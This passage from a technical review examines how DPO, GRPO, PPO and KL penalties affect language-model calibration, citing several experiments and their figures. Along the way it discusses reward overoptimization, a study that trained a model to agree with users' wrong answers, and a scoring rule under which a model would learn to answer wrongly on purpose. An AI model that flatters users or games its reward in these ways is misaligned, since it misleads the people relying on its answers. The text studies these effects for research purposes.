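Mistral's first-token margin grew steadily, but Qwen3-8B's stayed near 2.20 under DPO. Huang and colleagues give no ECE for the Qwen3-8B run, so it shows that continued DPO does not always increase the first-token margin, but not whether calibration held up.

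They also trained a Llama-3.1-8B model for two epochs, starting from Tülu 3's supervised checkpoint. Between the first epoch and the second, its first-token margin rose from 1.766 to 1.855, its first-token entropy fell from 1.482 to 1.391 nats, and its accuracy dropped by 0.4 percentage points. High-confidence errors rose from 102 to 132, or 29%. Mistral's count rose by 7% over the same interval in the main table, or 3% in the conflicting one. The Llama model's larger percentage partly reflects its small starting count. Two checkpoints also can't show whether a change was gradual.

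Three epochs of PPO left ECE unchanged in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, but this training may have been too light to cause either a gradual or a sudden loss of calibration.

### Sharp changes between neighbouring values of β

The strongest claim of abrupt change concerns reasoning. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three base models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) with DPO at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1. Each run started from the base model and used LoRA for 200 steps with a batch size of 4. Pollanen tested the models on 14 probes of logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims. Each probe's score is the log probability per token of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means that the model favours the right answer.

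These scores consist of the same log odds that determine confidence, so a sudden shift in them across many questions could change ECE. However, the scores do not measure calibration, and 14 probes would be too few to measure it.

In Mistral-7B, the average score on the three logic probes was negative at low and high β and positive only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen describes this as a phase transition, a physics term for a qualitative change over a narrow range of a control setting. However, the scores change less sharply than their signs. They climb from −0.65 at β = 0.001 to −0.23 at 0.006, stay between −0.06 and +0.16 from 0.008 to 0.020, and fall to −0.44 at 0.050. Apart from some scatter near the top, this looks like a hump that happens to peak near zero. For a one-token answer, moving from −0.23 to +0.16 raises the relative probability of the right answer from 44% to 54%.

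Crossing zero could still make ECE jump if training flipped many nearly tied answers at once, but the probes don't show how common such near-ties are on real question sets.

The scatter near the top is also within the range of random variation. The main sweep used one random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run. At β = 0.006, Pollanen ran five seeds, and the logic score in Mistral-7B had a standard deviation of about 0.13 (variance 0.016). In a separate test at β = 0.010, the average over five seeds was +0.29, compared with +0.04 in the main sweep. A single-seed sweep with this much noise can't locate a boundary between β = 0.008 and 0.009.

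The training process gives better evidence for a real break. Pollanen found that the preference margin changed 37% less from one step to the next at β = 0.009 than at β = 0.008. The final preference margin fell from 7.3 to 5.0 between the same two settings. These figures also come from one seed, and not all three models showed the break. LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stayed negative at every β, and Qwen-1.5-7B's scores changed smoothly.

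*The Viscosity of Logic* also reports that the path of training affects the results. One group of Mistral runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. Another trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then for 200 more at 0.01. The second group had worse logic scores, −0.12 on average compared with +0.29, and worse formatting scores, −1.02 compared with −0.76. For logic, a paired t-test over five seeds gave p = 0.032, and a two-sided rank test gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs.

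Pollanen concludes that exposure to the higher β does lasting damage. But the second group also trained for twice as long, and the test had no runs of 400 steps at β = 0.01, so the extra steps alone could explain the lower scores. Either way, the comparison doesn't show whether the decline was sudden, because it uses only final scores.

### A collapse in benchmark scores at low β

In a larger experiment, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (*GAW-PO*, 2026) found a much steeper decline. They trained the supervised checkpoint of OLMo-3-7B on about 209,000 preference pairs for one epoch (about 1,630 steps), updating all the weights. They tested seven values of β from 0.2 to 0.002 and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Plain DPO scored highest at about β = 0.02. Below that, its average score fell sharply, and at β = 0.002 the model lost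 almost all its ability.

The fall extends over three β settings, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002, each about half the one before or less, so it is a steep slope across a tenfold change in β rather than a break between two neighbouring values. Calibration was not measured, and the change in ECE cannot be inferred from the collapse alone. For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 40% to 2% while its mean confidence stays at 0.60, its ECE rises from 0.20 to 0.58. If the model instead becomes incoherent and its confidence falls to 0.05, its ECE could be only 0.03.

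The sweep implies a large change within a run at β = 0.002, where training starts from a working model and ends with a broken one. The final scores can't show whether the model broke abruptly or gradually.

Training length may determine whether the collapse happens. Pollanen lowered β to 0.0005 without destroying Mistral-7B's arithmetic, and the model's probe scores on arithmetic stayed between +2.3 and +2.8. Those runs processed 800 pairs with LoRA, whereas the OLMo runs processed more than 250 times as many and updated the full model. At a low β, the gradient on a pair fades only once the pair's margin is very large, so a long run can do far more damage than a short one. The models and data also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Pollanen also recorded a score of zero on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, at β = 0.002, but treated it as an evaluation fault and excluded it.

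The collapse also depends on the form of the loss. Dutulescu and colleagues changed how strongly DPO penalizes each token of the rejected response. They compared each token's gradient with that of the preferred responses to measure whether lowering the token's probability would also push the model away from those responses. Tokens for which it would received weights as low as 0.27, and the others received weights up to 0.73. Plain DPO gives every token a weight of 1. With this change, the average score kept improving as β fell, reaching 47.8 at β = 0.002, compared with 41.0 for plain DPO at the usual β of 0.1.

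A low β and a full epoch of training therefore did not ruin the model without DPO's uniform penalty on rejected tokens, which also drives the squeezing effect. Smaller penalties explain only part of the benefit of reweighting, since random or uniform weights with the same average did worse than the gradient-based ones. The reweighted model may also have drifted less from its reference.

Calibration studies have not covered the range of β in which OLMo-3's benchmark scores collapsed. Wang and colleagues tested no β below 0.1. Huang and colleagues trained for one epoch at β = 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 and found ECEs of 0.370, 0.377 and 0.389. Each halving of β raised ECE by about 0.01, with no abrupt jump, but OLMo-3's scores were also stable over that range.

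### An accuracy threshold between two regimes

Xiao and colleagues offer a theory with two regimes, which might seem to predict an abrupt loss of calibration. The regimes are separated by a threshold, $a^*$, the highest accuracy that a model of a given architecture can have with an ECE of zero. They call a model with accuracy $a$ below $a^*$ calibratable, because it could reach perfect calibration without becoming less accurate. Above $a^*$, perfect calibration is impossible by definition.

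To put numbers on this, they measure how far a model's probabilities are from those of the best calibrated model, $p^*$, averaged over questions and the $k$ answer options:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl|p^*_j(x) - \hat p_j(x)\bigr|\right]$$

This target calibration error is never smaller than classwise ECE, a version of ECE that checks the probability of every option instead of only the top one. They also prove that, for any accuracy $a$, some model with that accuracy has a target calibration error of at most $2|a^* - a|$. For such a model, it follows that

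$$0 \le \text{ECE} \le 2(a^* - a) \;\text{ below the threshold}, \qquad 0 < \text{ECE} \le 2(a - a^*) \;\text{ above it}$$

If the threshold is 60%, the ceiling is 0.20 at 50% accuracy, 0.02 at 59%, 0 at 60%, 0.02 at 61% and 0.20 at 70%. Because the ceiling shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches the threshold from either side, the lowest achievable error is zero at the threshold and can grow only gradually beyond it. Crossing the threshold therefore does not force ECE to jump.

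The ceiling also holds only for a suitable model at each accuracy, not for every model. The DPO-trained Tülu model had an accuracy of 62% and an ECE of 0.195, and the theory allows an ECE that high at any distance from the threshold. The theorems also assume a model that can represent any probability distribution over responses. Taken literally, this would include always giving the right answer with complete confidence, so the threshold would be 100% and no model could be above it.

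Even if the threshold exists, it poorly explains the decline in calibration under DPO. Accuracy in the ten-epoch Mistral run fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. If the model started below the threshold, it moved further below it, towards accuracies where perfect calibration is easier to reconcile with performance.

Xiao and colleagues expect preference-trained models to start below the threshold, and they tested this by trying to recalibrate four of them. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains a model on the correct option letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three datasets. A second version, regularized CFT, also trains it to predict the text of the questions and adds a calibration penalty. For the penalty, they sort answers into bins by confidence, compute the accuracy in each bin, and push the model's confidence towards that accuracy, repeating the process as the model changes.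 They tested the fine-tuned models on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after CFT | ECE after regularized CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after CFT | Accuracy after regularized CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
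| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

CFT lowered ECE by 65% to 88% and slightly raised accuracy, as expected if these models had been in the calibratable regime. Regularized CFT raised accuracy far more but left ECE higher than CFT did, though still well below its original level. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had crossed the threshold. But the two versions use different losses, and the results are single end points, so they don't show how ECE behaves at the crossing. There is also no independent way to locate the threshold, which the paper lists as an open problem.

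Five epochs of CFT on 3,000 questions undid most of the miscalibration on similar questions. On ARC-Challenge, a science test that the training did not include, CFT lowered ECE from 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069. Temperature scaling, which leaves the weights unchanged, did slightly better than CFT on that test for two of the four models. These multiple-choice results show no sign of the lasting damage that Pollanen reports for reasoning, although these models received correct answers to learn from and Pollanen's did not.

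### How widely spaced checkpoints can hide a jump

In the measurements so far, factual ECE, accuracy and the first-token margin change gradually as DPO continues. Benchmark scores and, less convincingly, logic probes change steeply, but between runs with different values of β. Only the count of high-confidence errors may have jumped during a single run, and only in one of its two versions.

The checkpoints in the ten-epoch run are too far apart to rule out a jump in ECE. Epochs 5 and 8 are about 560 steps apart, almost three times the length of one of Pollanen's complete runs. If ECE had risen by 0.03 within 20 of those steps and barely changed during the rest, the table would look the same. However, if ECE never fell between checkpoints, no single jump after epoch 1 can have exceeded 0.037, the largest rise from one checkpoint to the next. The table would not show a larger spike that reversed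 before the next checkpoint.

The ten-epoch table has no entry for the model before training, so we can't use it to bound how suddenly calibration changed during the first epoch. A fast change is also most plausible in that epoch, because the DPO gradient is strongest while the margins are still small. Wang and colleagues tracked ECE throughout training, but they smoothed their curves, which spreads any sudden change over many later points.

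Closer checkpoints would bring the opposite risk of mistaking a measurement artefact for a jump. A count of errors made with confidence above 0.95 can jump when a cluster of errors moves from 0.94 to 0.96, and binned ECE can jump when answers cross the edge of a bin. Bin edges do not affect ECE if a model is overconfident in every bin. A jump in ECE in such a model would also have to appear in mean confidence or accuracy, which are both easy to record at every checkpoint.

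## Whether a KL penalty protects calibration in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, a KL penalty seems to protect calibration on questions unlike those in training, mainly by keeping the model accurate on them. In the clearest experiment, a small model's ECE doubled without a penalty and rose by about a fifth with one. However, changes to the reward have changed ECE much more than the penalty did, including in runs with no penalty.

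### Drift measured on the model's own samples

DPO trains on responses collected beforehand. In online training, the model keeps writing new responses, each response receives a score, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can be a preference reward from a reward model or a verifiable reward from an automatic check.

The training program computes the KL penalty from the same samples by averaging ln(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the responses in the batch. If training moves two answers from 50% each to 90% and 10%, as in the example that introduced KL divergence, each sample of the favoured answer contributes ln 1.8 = 0.59 and each sample of the other contributes ln 0.2 = −1.61. Single samples can therefore be negative, but their average approaches the true divergence of 0.37 nats. With 512 samples, the standard error is about 0.03 nats.

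Developers can log the model's drift from the reference model at every step with almost no extra computation, because the KL penalty already uses both models' probabilities. DPO doesn't provide this measurement during training, since its loss doesn't require the model to generate responses. But the drift log covers only the training prompts, not the questions used to test calibration.

### Coefficients, targets and early stopping

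A developer can set a KL budget in three ways. With a fixed coefficient β, the model drifts until the penalty for another nat of KL divergence exceeds the reward it brings. With a KL target, the training program raises β when the logged drift is above the target and lowers it when the drift is below. Early stopping ends the run once the drift reaches a limit, with or without a penalty.

In the earlier example with two answers, all three methods can produce the same model. Training to the optimum at β = 0.3 gave a drift of 0.05 nats and raised confidence in A from 0.60 to 0.75. A target of 0.05 nats would bring β to about 0.3, and a run without a penalty would pass through the same model before becoming more confident. The methods can match because this model has only one probability to change. In a real model, equal KL budgets can give different calibration, as the example with five names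 showed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared a KL penalty with early stopping, but they measured reward, not calibration. They trained models against a proxy reward model and scored them with a separate "gold" reward model, used in place of human judgments. When they varied the penalty, the gold reward still depended only on the KL distance the model had reached. The penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, much as early stopping would. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards, so they set it to zero in their other reinforcement learning experiments.

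Even without a KL penalty, PPO limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that this limit makes the model drift from its initial version much more slowly. The limit also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, for reasons they could not explain.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that this earlier work fitted to the gold reward:

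$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Reward rises with drift, peaks, and then falls. Whatever the constants, it returns to its starting level when the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. When GPT-4's judgements of the responses replaced the gold reward, the same formula fitted DPO and similar methods with half the error of a quadratic curve.

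If calibration behaved like gold reward, as the drift view implies, a KL penalty would protect it no better than stopping training earlier. To test this, researchers would need to plot ECE against KL for several penalty coefficients.

### Training on mathematics with and without a penalty

*CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a penalty's effect on calibration. The researchers trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics problems for 700 steps, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. One of their algorithms was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. They ran it without a penalty, with the usual KL penalty at β = 0.04, and with a modified penalty called skew KL.

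They then measured calibration on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. They asked each question ten times and took the share of the most common option as the model's confidence, which reflects the probabilities the model assigns rather than a confidence it states in words. The MATH column shows how often at least one of four attempts was right.

| Model | Penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
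|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Before training | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| 3B | None | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| 3B | KL | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| 3B | Skew KL | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |
| 7B | Before training | 49.8% | 56.4% | 0.089 |
| 7B | None | 72.4% | 41.2% | 0.145 |
| 7B | KL | 60.2% | 57.6% | 0.095 |
| 7B | Skew KL | 69.9% | 55.7% | 0.086 |

The KL penalty prevented 79% of the rise in ECE in the 3B model and 89% in the 7B model, but it also halved the gain on MATH. Two other algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, gave similar results. Without the penalty, their ECEs were 0.240 and 0.260 in the 3B model and about 0.150 in the 7B model. With the penalty, all four ECEs were between 0.088 and 0.131.

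Lost accuracy is enough to explain the high ECE of the unpenalized models, which Li and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. TruthfulQA accuracy fell by more than ECE rose in all six unpenalized runs. In the 3B model trained with GRPO, accuracy fell by 13.9 points while ECE rose by 0.108. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence fell from about 59% to 56%. This estimate is rough because the accuracy figures come from a single answer to each question, while the ECEs come from the majority answer among ten.

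They base their explanation on entropy, which they tracked throughout training in the 3B model. Without a penalty, the average entropy of the model's token predictions fell steadily to almost zero. With the KL penalty it levelled off much higher, and with skew KL it settled in between. A plateau is expected because the optimum of a penalized objective lies at a finite distance from the reference model. But the training problems were mathematical, and a model that has become certain about mathematics does not necessarily become more certain about common misconceptions.

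The confidence measure may also understate sharpening. A model that is evenly split between two options will seldom produce each one exactly five times in ten draws, so the larger share averages 62% rather than 50%. The measure therefore overstates confidence most for the least certain models, which may have inflated the base models' ECE.

Li and colleagues also trained the 3B model only on responses with above-average rewards or only on those with below-average rewards. Without a KL penalty, training on the above-average responses raised ECE to 0.190 and made the model overconfident. Training on the below-average responses raised ECE to 0.242 and made the model underconfident, so even its correct answers had low confidence. The KL penalty lowered these figures to 0.142 and 0.171. Unrestrained drift can therefore make a model overconfident or underconfident, and ordinary GRPO mixes the two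 kinds of update.

### A penalty that permits more drift

Skew KL matters for the drift view because it allows large movements that ordinary KL would punish. It replaces the reference in the penalty with a mixture of the reference and the trained model:

$$D_{\text{skew}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\alpha\,\pi_\theta(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

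where $y$ is a single token and α is 0.8. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9. Ordinary KL charges ln 900 = 6.8 nats each time the model produces the token. Skew KL charges only 0.22, which is also the most it can charge for any token. It still resists strongly when training tries to eliminate a token that the reference model often uses.

The skew KL models therefore probably drifted further than the KL models. Yet their ECEs were within 0.013 of each other across both sizes and all three algorithms, and the skew KL models kept most of the gain on MATH. This suggests that how far a model drifts matters less than whether training destroys the reference model's knowledge. The evidence is incomplete because Li and colleagues do not report the KL that any run reached.

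They also did not test early stopping. The KL-penalized 3B model ended at 51% on MATH. An unpenalized GRPO run would have passed that score well before its last step, and its ECE at that point might have been just as low. Early stopping is less likely to explain the skew KL result, since the model trained with skew KL reached nearly the same MATH score as the unpenalized one with a much lower ECE.

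### A reward for agreeing with wrong answers

A reward for falsehood should be a harder test of the penalty than a verifiable reward, which at least favours the truth. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with users who proposed wrong answers to trivia questions. The reward was 1 for agreement, −1 for contradiction and 0.2 for a neutral reply. Words such as "certainly" and "definitely" could add up to 0.5. Training ran for 750 steps with LoRA at β = 0.1.

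Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities of the option letters on 1,000 MMLU questions. ECE was 0.097 (95% interval 0.075 to 0.126) before training and 0.103 (0.082 to 0.135) afterwards. A permutation test gave p = 0.38, so the difference could easily be chance, and the results do not show the collapse in the paper's title. Accuracy fell from 55.6% to 54.9%, which would account for the whole increase in ECE if the model was overconfident in every bin.

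A strong penalty is one possible reason for the small effect, but Sahoo did not test a weaker penalty or no penalty. GRPO also had few agreeable responses to reinforce, since the model corrected the user twice in a check on three prompts before training. And the MMLU questions did not include an answer proposed by a user, so a model could have learned to give in to users and still answered these questions as before.

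The training loss gives a rough estimate of how far the model moved. In GRPO, the reward part of the loss nearly cancels within each group of responses, so the remaining loss is about β times the KL per token. The final loss of 0.016 would then mean a drift of 0.16 nats per token, or up to 10 nats over the maximum response length of 64 tokens. If this estimate is right, the model moved a long way on sycophancy prompts with little effect on its calibration elsewhere.

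Sahoo estimates that detecting a change of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The wide intervals are also a reason to read *CARE-RFT* with caution, since TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. The gap between 0.210 and 0.125 is probably real, but the gaps between KL and skew KL are too small to rank the two.

### Reinforcement learning on the tested tasks

A weak KL penalty does not necessarily harm calibration if the model is trained on the tasks used to test it. *Know When You're Wrong* compared supervised training, GRPO and DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each run for 1,600 steps on the same seven tasks. GRPO's KL coefficient was 0.001, a fortieth of the one in *CARE-RFT*, and DPO's β was 0.05. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label or, for free-form answers, the probability of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer. AUROC in the table is the chance that a right answer has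 higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. DPO's AUROC supports this, but GRPO's AUROC barely changed, and ECE fell under both methods. The paper notes that ECE fell because accuracy rose. On the four classification tasks, GRPO raised mean accuracy from 82.0% to 85.5%, while mean confidence rose only from 98.5% to 99.4%.

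The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was almost always certain of its labels, so GRPO had little room to make it more confident. The experiment can't show how much a first round of reinforcement learning harms calibration under a weak KL penalty. The last stage of Tülu 3 applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to a less confident model, and high-confidence errors rose by more than a third.

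Drift improved calibration in the supervised run, which had no KL penalty and reduced ECE by almost four fifths. The run must have changed the model's label probabilities substantially, since mean confidence in the least confident tenth of answers on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, fell from 94% to 61%. Accuracy on those answers was 58%.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

The rival to the drift explanation is that the reward itself trains models to be overconfident. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found such a bias in preference rewards in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low one (0 to 3) to another. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the high confidence score, even when people had rejected the response.

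This bias applies to the confidence a model states in words. A reward model scores only the text, so it cannot directly reward a high token probability. It can lead a model to write "Confidence: 9" after every answer, but the model's token probabilities might still be well calibrated.

A KL penalty limits the effect of such a bias but does not remove it. As in the example with answers A and B, if stating 9 earned 0.2 more reward than stating 5, the odds of 9 over 5 would be multiplied by 7.4 at β = 0.1.

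Leng and colleagues therefore tried to correct the reward, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Ordinary PPO made stated confidence less calibrated than it had been before, while generally improving accuracy. In one correction, PPO-M, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence after responses that people had chosen and low confidence after those they had rejected. In another, PPO-C, they removed the stated confidence before scoring and then adjusted the reward:

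$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward if the response scores 1 above the average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores 1 below.

Both corrections lowered ECE relative to ordinary PPO and either improved accuracy or left it about the same. On GSM8K, PPO-M lowered Llama3-8B's ECE by 0.064 and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Leng and colleagues also ran PPO with the same requests for confidence but the original reward model, and it did worse than either correction, so the benefit came from the reward and not from practice at stating confidence. Neither method checks responses against correct answers, so a model trained this way learns to be confident in responses that the reward model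 scores highly, which may still be wrong.

### Rewards that score stated confidence

Verifiable rewards can also encourage overconfidence, because the usual reward ignores confidence altogether. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term that scores it:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1 earns 0.20. A model that states its true chance of success $p$ earns $p^2$ on average, so it still does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

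Some scoring rules lack this property. If the second term were the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the honest answer above would earn −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0. The model would therefore learn to be wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They used either the binary reward or the new one, with no KL penalty in either case.

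| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the binary reward, accuracy and ECE added up to about 1 in both settings, as they would if the model's stated confidence were always 100%. On the six other tests, the trained model's accuracy was close to the base model's, so the rise in ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 came from higher stated confidence. In *CARE-RFT*, by contrast, accuracy fell sharply and confidence, measured by sampling, probably did not rise.

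The confidence term lowered ECE far below the base model's level with no limit on drift. The new prompt, which asked the model to reason about its uncertainty, explains little of this improvement. When Damani and colleagues gave that prompt to the model trained on binary rewards, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence term still had an ECE of 0.09 when they told it to skip this reasoning.

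These improvements are in stated confidence. For the model trained on binary rewards, the average probability of the answer's tokens was about as badly calibrated as its stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.36. This is because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning, so each token was nearly certain by the time it wrote the answer down. The confidence term does not score these probabilities, so it could leave them just as overconfident.

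### How GRPO's normalization creates overconfidence

A reward that favours honest probabilities can still produce an overconfident model if the algorithm distorts the reward. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The model stated a probability between 1% and 99%, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability.

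Standard GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, produced a model with an ECE of 0.292. Without the division, ECE was 0.036. PPO and RLOO, which never divide by the standard deviation, gave 0.038 and 0.040. All four models were trained with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and had an accuracy of 67% or 68%.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a GRPO group contains two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, 0.9 scores 0.25 higher than 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.9 scores 1.10 lower. On average, 0.9 scores 0.15 lower, because the rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gain. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the gain and the loss the same size. Since 0.9 scores higher 70% of the time, GRPO reinforces it, and the same logic favours 0.99 over 0.9.

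This bias arises only when outcomes vary for the same question. When a question has one fixed right answer, the division scales all the rewards in a group by the same number and cannot reverse their order. The bias therefore doesn't explain the high ECE of the unpenalized models in *CARE-RFT*.

The gene experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of drift, because Bereket and Leskovec do not report the KL that each model reached. The models had the same KL coefficient β, but dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward and not the penalty. With a standard deviation of 0.25, this has the same effect as cutting β to a quarter of its value.

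Their synthetic experiment comes closer to a comparison at equal drift. A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each of 20 categories of question. With standard GRPO, it settled on 0.01 or 0.99 in every category, and its ECE was 0.239. Without the division, its predictions matched the true frequencies, and its ECE was 0.002. If the model started with equal weight on all 99 choices and ended with nearly all its weight on one, it drifted by about ln 99, or 4.6 nats, in both cases. The drift would be somewhat smaller in a case where the model still spread its weight over a few neighbouring values. A KL penalty towards the starting model would therefore have restrained the well-calibrated model about as much as the overconfident one.
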